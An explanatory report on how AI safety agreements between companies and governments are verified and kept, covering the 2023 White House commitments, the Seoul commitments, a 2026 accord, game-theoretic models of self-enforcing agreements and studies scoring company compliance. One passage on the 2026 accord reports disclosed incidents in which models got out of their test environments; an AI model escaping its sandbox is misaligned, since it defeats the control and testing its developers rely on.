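# How AI safety agreements among firms and governments are verified and kept over many years

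## The agreements and what it means to keep one

An AI safety agreement is a stated commitment on AI safety that a developer or government makes to or with other parties. It can be a voluntary pledge, a contract, a code of practice or a treaty. The current series of agreements began in the United States. The law firm Slaughter and May reports in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the White House secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on 21 July 2023. Companies made pledges at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a European code of practice followed in 2025. In September 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord with the US president, and the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents.

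Most of these texts concern frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines them as general-purpose models that handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced ones. A model that meets this definition in 2024 stops meeting it as better ones appear. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other definitions that the White House used in 2023. The July text applied to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the September wording, a small developer's next model can count even if it is years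 behind OpenAI's.

A safety framework is a developer's published document setting out which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR (2025), compares twelve of them. Typically the company names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a threshold of capability at which the danger becomes severe. It tests its models against that threshold, often both during training and before release. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and tighter limits on what users can do with it. Many frameworks also describe when the company would stop altogether. In the OpenAI framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to create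 a known threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well.

A company writes its framework alone and can change it without anyone's consent, so the framework is not itself an agreement. The company has promised others only that it will have a framework and follow it.

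### Why developers and governments make commitments

Voluntary measures appeal partly because they are flexible. Wang and colleagues note that they let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and align their practice across countries with different legal systems. Governments get written commitments before a legislature acts, and the 2023 signatories said they intended to keep theirs until regulation on the same issues came into force. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, found that states, firms and activists in areas well outside AI also often choose looser arrangements over binding ones.

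Competition is another motive. A developer that holds a model back for two months of testing loses less if its rivals do the same, so it has a reason to trade its promise for theirs. Companies may also make promises for the sake of appearance. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

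Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three dimensions for grading agreements between states, which also work for company pledges. *Obligation* is how far a commitment legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their conduct by the rules and procedures of law. *Precision* is how unambiguously the rules define what the parties must, may or must not do. *Delegation* is how much authority the parties have given a third party to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

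Each dimension can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but gives almost no authority to any outside body. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. American antitrust law combines a vague rule with strong delegation. The Sherman Act forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", and courts have worked out case by case what that means.

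Vagueness matters more where no such court exists. Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors governed by a norm then usually interpret it themselves. Most AI agreements are in this position. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", with input from trusted actors such as their home governments, but each company decides for itself where to set them.

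The last column below grades the AI texts on the 2000 scale. The grades are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move some by a step.

| Agreement | Date | Parties | Legal status | Who checks | Obligation / precision / delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023, with later signatories in September 2023 and July 2024 | 16 companies; US government | Voluntary | Nobody | Low / low / low |
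| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, 20 since February 2025; UK and South Korean governments | Voluntary | Each company, which reports in public | Low / medium / low |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | 2025 | Developers that choose to sign; European Commission | Voluntary to sign, but tied to binding duties in the EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | Medium / medium / high |
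| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI; US president | Voluntary, not enforceable in law | An outside auditor that each company hires | Low / low / low |
| US–China incident channel | 25–26 September 2026 | The two governments | Parallel announcements | Nobody | Low / low / low |

The European code is the exception, because a public authority backs it and the duties in the AI Act bind a developer whether or not it signs. The accord is harder to judge. It gives an outsider a role, which the 2023 commitments did not. But it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard notes in *US AI accord*. An assessor whom the company picks also has no authority to rule on what the accord means. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", Hindustan Times reported in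 *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, and a moral bond alone amounts to almost no obligation.

ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, prints both governments' versions of the text on the US–China channel, and each covers the channel in a single sentence. Neither version defines an incident or sets a deadline for one side to notify the other. Washington's text refers to "SI" (super intelligence), while Beijing's refers to "AI". Abbott and colleagues cite a State Department manual according to which very general undertakings, with no criteria for performance, often reflect an intent not to be legally bound.

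An understanding from November 2026 ranks still lower on the scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. An outsider would therefore have to establish what the two leaders agreed to before checking whether they kept to it.

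Abbott and colleagues do not treat more legalization as better, so a low grade is not always a fault. They also show that soft agreements can later become more precise or more binding. States began the ozone regime in 1985 with a binding convention written mostly in general language, and added the detailed Montreal Protocol two years later. Something similar has started in AI, where California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which is close to what the Seoul signatories had promised voluntarily.

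### The Seoul commitments and who has acted on them

The Seoul text has signatories from North America, Europe, the Middle East and East Asia. Sixteen companies agreed to it on 21 May 2024, and Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. It also undertook to assess its models throughout their life, set risk thresholds, and explain how it would keep risks below them. If no safeguard can keep risks below the thresholds, the company commits "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy the model. A signatory may change its approach as the science develops, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons.

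By December 2025, ten months after the deadline for the original sixteen, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, all of them Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight signatories were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu. According to METR's earlier index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

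Counting documents also somewhat overstates how well the signatories complied. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, but not in those from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. It also found no conditions for halting deployment in Cohere's. So some companies met the duty to publish but left out the step that the Seoul text reserves for the worst case.

### Keeping a promise that changes nothing

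Several companies had begun to publish frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit in May 2024. Suppose one of them signs an agreement at the summit, promising to publish a framework that is already on its website. It keeps the promise in full. The case is awkward because people tend to conflate four notions that lead to different conclusions about it.

*Compliance* is conduct that matches what the agreement says, and here the company complied fully. *Effectiveness* is the reduction in risk that the agreement causes. The publication duty caused none here, because the company would have had the same document without Seoul. *Verification* means gathering evidence that lets one party judge another's compliance without relying on its word. Anyone can verify publication by visiting the company's website, but an outsider cannot check online whether its engineers follow the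 framework. *Enforcement* means consequences that make a breach do the party more harm than good. The Seoul text contains none, but even a heavy fine would not have changed this company's behaviour.

A high rate of compliance may mean only that the parties promised little. Abbott and colleagues illustrate this with speed limits. Drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour will all obey a limit of 55, and none of them will slow down. A vaguer instruction to "drive slowly" might bring them to 40 if they take "slowly" to mean ten below their usual speed. Conversely, if drivers who used to do 70 slow to 60 under the same limit of 55, they all break it, but the road is safer than before.

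Effectiveness is the hardest of the four to observe because it depends on what the company would have done otherwise. One could compare conduct before and after signing, or compare signatories with companies that did not sign, but both comparisons are difficult to interpret because careful companies may be the first to sign. Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 signatories on their public disclosures and found that earlier signatories tended to score higher. That pattern would appear whether the commitments improved behaviour or the White House had started with the companies that already behaved well. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they changed course at all.

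A promise to do what a company would do anyway can still matter later. A company that willingly publishes its safety framework in 2024 may want to withdraw it in 2027, when a competitor is ahead and investors are impatient. The promise may then have its first effect, three years after the signing, by keeping the framework in place.

### Why duration is a problem of its own

An agreement can outlast the tenure of the people who signed it. Jensen Huang signed the White House accord for Nvidia on 29 September 2026. By 19 November he had resigned, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Two weeks later the signatory companies agreed with the White House on deadlines for carrying out the accord, which Huang's successor will have to meet. Governments also change. In 2023 the Biden administration said it would "continue to remind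 these companies of their responsibilities". Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments, but that administration has left office and can no longer remind companies of them, and its executive order on AI is gone. Trump acknowledged a similar dependence on individuals when he told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

Ownership of the signing companies also changes. Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, but the White House's list of participating companies on 3 December, in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), names SpaceX instead. The one-page accord leaves open whether a pledge in one company's internal policy survives when that company becomes part of another.

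Models change quickly, so a text that defines its scope by comparison with a named model, as the first White House round did with GPT-4, soon covers almost every serious new model, including many its drafters would have thought unremarkable. The Seoul definition avoids this by changing with the state of the art, but a model that needed scrutiny last year can then fall outside the commitments this year even though it is no safer.

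Not every company signed these agreements. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, is not on the Seoul list. How hard it is for a signatory to keep its promise depends on what such rivals do, and it can become much harder even if the wording of the promise stays the same.

In international law, the principle of *pacta sunt servanda* requires parties to perform their agreements in good faith, even if their preferences change. A second doctrine, *rebus sic stantibus*, releases them if important conditions change materially. Most arms control treaties also include a formal right to withdraw when extraordinary events threaten a country's supreme interests. A state that wants to leave therefore has to claim an exception or announce its exit, and the other parties learn of it. Voluntary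 AI commitments have no equivalent. A company that has lost interest in a pledge can remain a signatory and do somewhat less each year. This leads to implementation drift, a growing gap between what the parties agreed and what they do or promise, without anyone openly deciding to change the agreement.

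## When keeping an agreement pays better than breaking it

How far a party drifts from an agreement depends partly on what it gains by drifting. Where no court can compel the parties, an agreement lasts only if each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Such an agreement is called *self-enforcing*. The standard tool for working out when an agreement is self-enforcing is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that this model has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s.

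### The basic condition

Suppose two AI developers agree to test every new model for two months before releasing it. In each period, say a quarter, a developer earns C if it complies, T if it secretly skips the tests while its rival complies, and P once the agreement has collapsed and both are rushing to release. Skipping the tests pays best in the short run and a collapse pays worst, so T > C > P.

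Whether keeping the agreement pays better also depends on two other numbers. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is what one unit of payoff next period is worth today. A developer with d = 0.9 treats $100 next quarter as worth $90 now. The detection probability p is the chance that the rival discovers an ongoing breach in a given period.

Two assumptions keep the algebra short. Once the rival discovers a breach, the agreement collapses in the next period and never recovers. There are also no false alarms, so a developer that complies never causes a collapse.

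Now let one developer consider cheating for a single period. It gains T − C at once. With probability p the rival finds out, and the developer then earns P instead of C in every later period. A loss of C − P per period, starting next period and lasting for ever, has a present value of d(C − P)/(1 − d). Complying pays at least as well as cheating if the expected loss is no smaller than the gain:

p · d(C − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − C

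Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives the usual form:

d · p · (C − P) ≥ (1 − d) · (T − C)

The condition is the same if a developer plans to cheat in every period until it is caught, because one that has escaped detection once faces the same choice again.

If C = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, cheating gains 2 now, and a collapse costs 2 in every later period. At d = 0.9, the condition holds if p, the chance of discovery each quarter, is at least 0.11. For a less patient developer, with d = 0.6, p must be at least 0.67.

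If T rises to 10, the patient developer has reason to keep the agreement only if the detection probability is at least 0.39. At d = 0.75, the formula requires a probability of 1.17, which is impossible, so the agreement fails even if the rival catches every breach in the quarter in which it happens. Outside evaluators and inspectors can raise p, but the parties also have to keep T − C small or C − P large.

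*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* similarly argues that, in a race between two states, an agreement is more stable the less a state can improve its chance of winning by defecting first, and the more the agreement reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt both. An agreement can therefore be less stable than another with equally good inspectors if it leaves each side able to gain a decisive lead quickly.

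### How late a discovery can come

Sometimes discovery is certain but slow. A secret training run might come to light only when the developer releases the model. The detection lag L is the number of periods between the start of a breach and its discovery. During those L periods the cheater earns T, and afterwards it earns P for ever. The present value of this plan is [T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L]/(1 − d), while complying for ever is worth C/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when:

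d^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − P)

In the first example the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. At d = 0.9, d^6 is 0.53 and d^7 is 0.48, so the agreement holds if the lag is six periods or fewer. The table gives both results for several cases, all with C = 3 and P = 1.

| T | d | Lowest sufficient detection probability | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 6 periods |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 2 periods |
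| 5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1 period |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 2 periods |
| 10 | 0.75 | None suffices | None |

Random checks deter cheating better than slow, predictable ones. If the chance of detection in each period is p = 0.11, a cheater lasts nine periods on average, which is longer than the six-period maximum at which a fixed delay still deters. The random check deters anyway because it may come in the next period, and a cheater loses far more if the agreement collapses early than if it collapses late.

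### A growing prize and a contest that someone can win

The numbers so far stay the same from one period to the next, but in AI the temptation to cheat, T − C, may grow. Suppose it starts at 2 and rises by half each period, while C and P do not change and d is 0.9. The needed detection probability rises from 0.11 to 0.84 after five periods, and after six even certain detection is not enough. The longest detection lag the agreement can tolerate at the start also falls from six periods to three, because an undetected cheater collects the growing gain. The agreement becomes harder to keep because T grows while C and P do not. If all three grew at the same rate, the future would weigh more and the agreement would become easier to keep.

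If the parties to an agreement can foresee when it will break down, it may collapse earlier. A party that expects a collapse in period six has no future cooperation to protect in period five, so it cheats then. Its rival can anticipate this and cheat in period four for the same reason. The agreement can last longer if the parties are uncertain about the date.

An agreement is harder to sustain when developers believe that the first to succeed ends the contest. They value future payoffs less because the contest may end before they receive them. If a developer has a discount factor of 0.95 but thinks there is a 20% chance each period that somebody finishes the race, its effective d is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. With T = 10, a detection probability of 0.18 would have been enough at 0.95, but no detection probability is enough at 0.76. The belief also adds the final prize to T. If a secret project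 can win in seven months and inspectors need nine to find it, punishment would come too late to deter even a patient developer.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to a pause in frontier development by two countries. Both stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps growing, doubling every six months in Gan's example. The later a country secretly restarts, the faster it reaches the frozen frontier, and the less time the other has to find out and respond. Inspectors who find a hidden project at a steady rate of 10% a month have about a 70% chance of finding it within twelve months, but only 45% within six. To deter a breach in a shorter window, the two countries must pay for more monitoring, and at some point the monitoring costs more than one of them gains from the pause.

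In the example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. Cooperation can be sustained only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Cooperation is harder to sustain when the two sides have similar capabilities. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. For comparison, under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause for five years.

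These dates are not forecasts, because they depend on assumed payoffs and on a scenario in which unrestrained development takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The direction of the effect is more robust, since it requires only that computing power grows while the frontier stays fixed. Gan also finds that mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, so meeting the condition makes cooperation possible, but two parties who each expect the other to race will still race.

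Real people may also respond to a race differently from the calculating players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 172 pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Contrary to the researchers' preregistered hypothesis, players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing a maximum of 60%.

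The rival's behaviour predicted choices better. Participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had just done so, and players who were behind played unsafe more often than players who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main hypotheses had failed, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. The participants also had no agreement to keep. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a heavier penalty alone would keep a developer acting safely when it sees its rival pulling ahead.

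### If winning the race is not worth much

This calculation assumes that T exceeds C. *The Manhattan Trap (2025)* disputes this for a race to artificial superintelligence, arguing that the race is so dangerous that even a successful cheater would do worse than under mutual restraint. It calls this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to comply if the other complies, and races only out of fear that the other will race.

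A fourth payoff, S, shows how much trust is enough. It is what a party earns when it complies and the other cheats, and it is the worst outcome. If q is the probability that the other side complies, then complying is the better choice when:

q ≥ (P − S)/[(P − S) + (C − T)]

If a party's payoff is 3 when both comply (C), 2 when it alone cheats (T), 1 when both cheat (P) and 0 when it alone complies (S), it expects to do at least as well by complying as by cheating if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to comply. If C rises to 10, because mutual restraint avoids a disaster, the threshold falls to about 11%. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. Verification would mainly serve to establish some initial trust, which would grow as each state watched the other comply.

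The argument depends on whether governments believe they could control superintelligence. A leader who thinks their own country could build it first and keep it under control will see the payoff from breaking the agreement, T, as enormous, and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma applies again. Evidence that the technology is hard to control can therefore stabilise an agreement without any change in the inspections. But it has to convince both sides, because the temptation to break the agreement returns if even one government expects to win safely.

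### Punishment when alarms can be false

Inspectors sometimes see what looks like a breach when there is none. A jump in a data centre's power use may come from a secret training run or from a surge in customers. Under the rule of permanent collapse, which game theorists call the "grim strategy", one such mistake ends the agreement. If false alarms occur in 5% of periods, the agreement has a 64% chance of collapsing within twenty periods even if nobody cheats.

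*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members have secretly agreed to limit their output. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean that a rival has cheated or that customers are buying less. The firms set a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all raise output for a fixed number of periods and then go back to cooperating. In equilibrium, no firm cheats, and every firm knows that a low price must be the result of weak demand. They still carry out the punishment, because cheating would be profitable without it.

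The same logic gives a rule for safety agreements. Let f be the chance of a false alarm when everyone complies, and p the chance of an alarm when someone cheats. Cheating raises the risk of punishment only by p − f. If K is the total cost of a punishment to a party, counted from the period in which it begins, complying pays when:

d · (p − f) · K ≥ T − C

With the earlier payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, and with d = 0.9, f = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the gain from cheating is 2. A three-period punishment produces an expected loss of 1.96, just too little to deter cheating, and a four-period punishment produces 2.41, which is enough. Permanent collapse produces 5.59, far more than deterrence requires, but false alarms also trigger it and lower the parties' payoffs. Each party's discounted average payoff per period is 2.73 with the four-period punishment and 2.38 with permanent collapse. Without false alarms,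 it would be 3.

A short punishment can still be severe, however, and the parties also have to decide how much evidence should trigger it. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti showed in 1986 that the best scheme for a cartel reserves severe punishment for the most incriminating signals. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986 (2010)*, Pearce explains that a lighter punishment over a wider range of signals is generally less efficient, because the wider range is worse at telling good behaviour from bad.

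Suppose the parties in the example above require stronger evidence before they punish, which cuts false alarms from 5% to 1% and the chance of catching a cheater from 50% to 30%. Each punishment must now last five periods instead of four, but they punish so rarely that the average payoff rises to 2.93. For an AI agreement, this favours requiring strong evidence and then responding with a serious, temporary penalty, rather than imposing a small penalty for every anomaly.

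### Do parties break agreements on purpose?

The discussion so far treats a breach as a choice someone makes for gain. The managerial and enforcement schools disagree about how often that is true. For the managerial school, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states rarely set out to break treaties, and that most problems call for management, not punishment. For the enforcement school, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this conclusion rests on a biased sample of treaties.

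The managerial argument presumes that states tend to comply with treaties. Officials don't have time to reconsider whether following each rule is worthwhile, so they follow rules by default. States also help write the treaties they sign and need not sign ones that go against their interests. And officials generally feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes present the presumption of compliance as a useful working assumption, because they doubt that anyone could measure overall compliance. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

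Downs and colleagues accept that states usually comply with treaties, but they think this is because states choose treaties that are easy to keep. They compare states to a school orchestra that rehearses far less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music.

A treaty's *depth* is the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Breaking a shallow treaty gains a state little more than keeping it, so almost any chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, much as both sides had planned.

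Downs and colleagues use a trade model to show why deeper agreements need enforcement. Two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5% cut. Even a permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%.

The schools also disagree about what causes breaches. Chayes and Chayes name three main causes: ambiguous language, a lack of capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy or a society. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help.

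Downs and colleagues offer as a counterexample the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which they call the most ambitious arms control agreement ever written. It let the parties convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came out closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. Parts of the treaty were vague, but confusion or poverty can hardly explain why a country would understate a warship's weight. They add that governments broke trade rules mostly because domestic industries rewarded them for protection.

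Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend procedures for settling disputes, practical help, and openness about what each party is doing. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value. When a party's conduct looks suspicious, the others keep asking it to explain until it runs out of excuses and must either comply or openly defy the rule.

One example is a Soviet early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required such radars to be along the edge of the country, but this one was 700 kilometres from the border. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. After years of American complaints, it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout.

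The same case can support the enforcement school, because the United States had also made progress on future arms agreements depend on a solution. Losing a later deal is a punishment even if no treaty lists it as one. Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that the expectation of punishment helped sustain some US–Soviet agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions.

In the model's terms, the managerial school focuses mostly on noise. Ambiguous rules produce false alarms, and punishing a party that cannot comply harms both sides without deterring anyone. The enforcement school focuses on cases where the rules are clear, the parties are able to comply and T is high. Both schools can be right about different agreements, or about the same agreement at different times.

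### Evidence that would separate the two schools

A high rate of compliance fits both accounts, so it can't show which is right. Downs and colleagues propose two better tests. The first is to look for deep agreements that have lasted with little enforcement, which should be common if the managerial school is right. The second is to check whether ambiguity, incapacity and delay really explain known breaches. Breaches are less distorted by selection than treaties are, because treaties that states are tempted to break will show up more often among the failures, even if states sign few of them.

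The evidence from deep agreements supports the enforcement school less clearly than its members would like. The START agreement cut nuclear warheads by about 40% and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its arsenal anyway. That is reasonable, but it leaves depth as hard to measure as effectiveness, because both depend on what a state would have done without the agreement.

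Cases in which the rules changed over time should be more informative, but often too much changed at once. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and nearly all owners complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that port authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that the authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The reform made violations both easier to detect and more heavily penalized, so we can't tell from its success which change mattered more. A case in which only one of them changed would be a better test.

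The Seoul commitments allow a small version of such a test. IBM and Samsung both missed the deadline for a framework on severe risks, though both have the staff to write one. Each published a different kind of document, so either might say it had read the commitment differently. The British and South Korean governments could remove that excuse by stating that these documents do not count. If the companies then published proper frameworks, ambiguity would have been the problem. If they did so only after losing a contract or being fined for the omission, the enforcement school would have the better explanation. Even then, the result would apply only to shallow duties, because publishing a document costs a company little compared with halting a profitable model.

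## Turning a signed text into duties that can be checked

IBM and Samsung could claim to have read the Seoul commitment differently only because its wording was ambiguous. A company's first step in *implementation*, turning a signed text into practice, is to choose a reading. It then has to make someone responsible for the duty, set a deadline, and name the evidence that would show the duty was completed.

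One commitment that companies made to the White House in 2023 was "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To make this checkable, a company first has to decide which jobs require access, and whether an engineer who can run the model but not copy its weights has "access". It might then make its head of security responsible for removing everyone else's access within three months. The evidence would be lists of authorised staff from before and after, along with the system's access logs. If the company sets no deadline, it can do nothing for years and still claim to be working on it.

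A company can take many steps to implement an agreement and still not comply with it. For example, it might write a policy and appoint a head of security but leave 300 contractors able to copy the weights.

### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

The White House set out the 2023 commitments in a three-page document that did not define satisfactory conduct, so Wang and colleagues had to define it before they could score any company. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a passage of the original text. To pass on "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

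The researchers applied all 30 questions to each of the 16 signatories. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest, and blamed much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or four indicators. Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to publish anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

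| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
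| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The 17% average for weight security comes from the paper's abstract, which reports that eleven companies scored zero. A table in the same paper gives Palantir full marks instead of zero, which raises the average to 23%. The lower figure fits better with the researchers' remark that only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

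The 92% at the top of the table overstates compliance because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they passed without having anything to mark. The other eight averaged 84%.

### Why a zero is not a breach

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or kept it and published nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to disclose anything, and a company with good protection against insider theft has a reason not to describe it.

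A zero is stronger evidence that a company lacks a measure if the company would be likely to publicise it. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a given measure. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws wants them to know, so suppose it would publish the scheme 90% of the time. If the observer finds nothing, the chance that the scheme exists falls to about 9%. But if a company with an insider-threat programme would publish evidence of it only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 44%.

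By this reasoning, the 34% for reward schemes may be more worrying than the 17% for weight security. But the researchers add that at least one company had publicly met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

A pass does not prove compliance either, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta passed on protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers judged some companies more strictly than the companies judged themselves. Meta claimed that it met the commitment on sharing information by releasing material to the public, but the researchers credited this only as public reporting. Salesforce cited its reward scheme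 for reporting flaws but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from this. Commitments should be precise about the goal and about what evidence would show that a company has reached it. They should also fit the company, since it makes little sense to demand stronger protection for model weights from a company that mostly does not develop models. A separate set of White House commitments in 2024, on sexual images made or spread without consent, gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to fit their different platforms. Finally, the public should be able to verify commitments, so the researchers want companies to report after signing. Anthropic already keeps a webpage that matches its commitments to its actions, though the page gives only Anthropic's view of its own record.

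### The 2026 accord, layer by layer

Outsiders can check conduct against an agreement only if they can read it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits" almost in full. By contrast, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the administration had refused to publish an AI model evaluation framework that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others.

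**Internal controls.** Each company promises "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The clause mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It does not specify how robust the controls must be or which findings would oblige a company to act, whereas a safety framework has thresholds for that purpose. The company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, this is very strict. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. The clause does not specify whether another such incident would be a breach or just a problem for the company to fix.

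Under the accord, the company will "empower" an internal team to ensure that the controls are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems. The accord does not specify how many people the team needs, or whether they may build the models they check or delay a release. "As intended" refers to the company's own intentions, so a weak filter that works as designed would pass. The 2023 commitments also used the word "empowering", and only Google and Inflection showed publicly that they had done it. Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which have all signed the accord, scored zero on the indicator for this.

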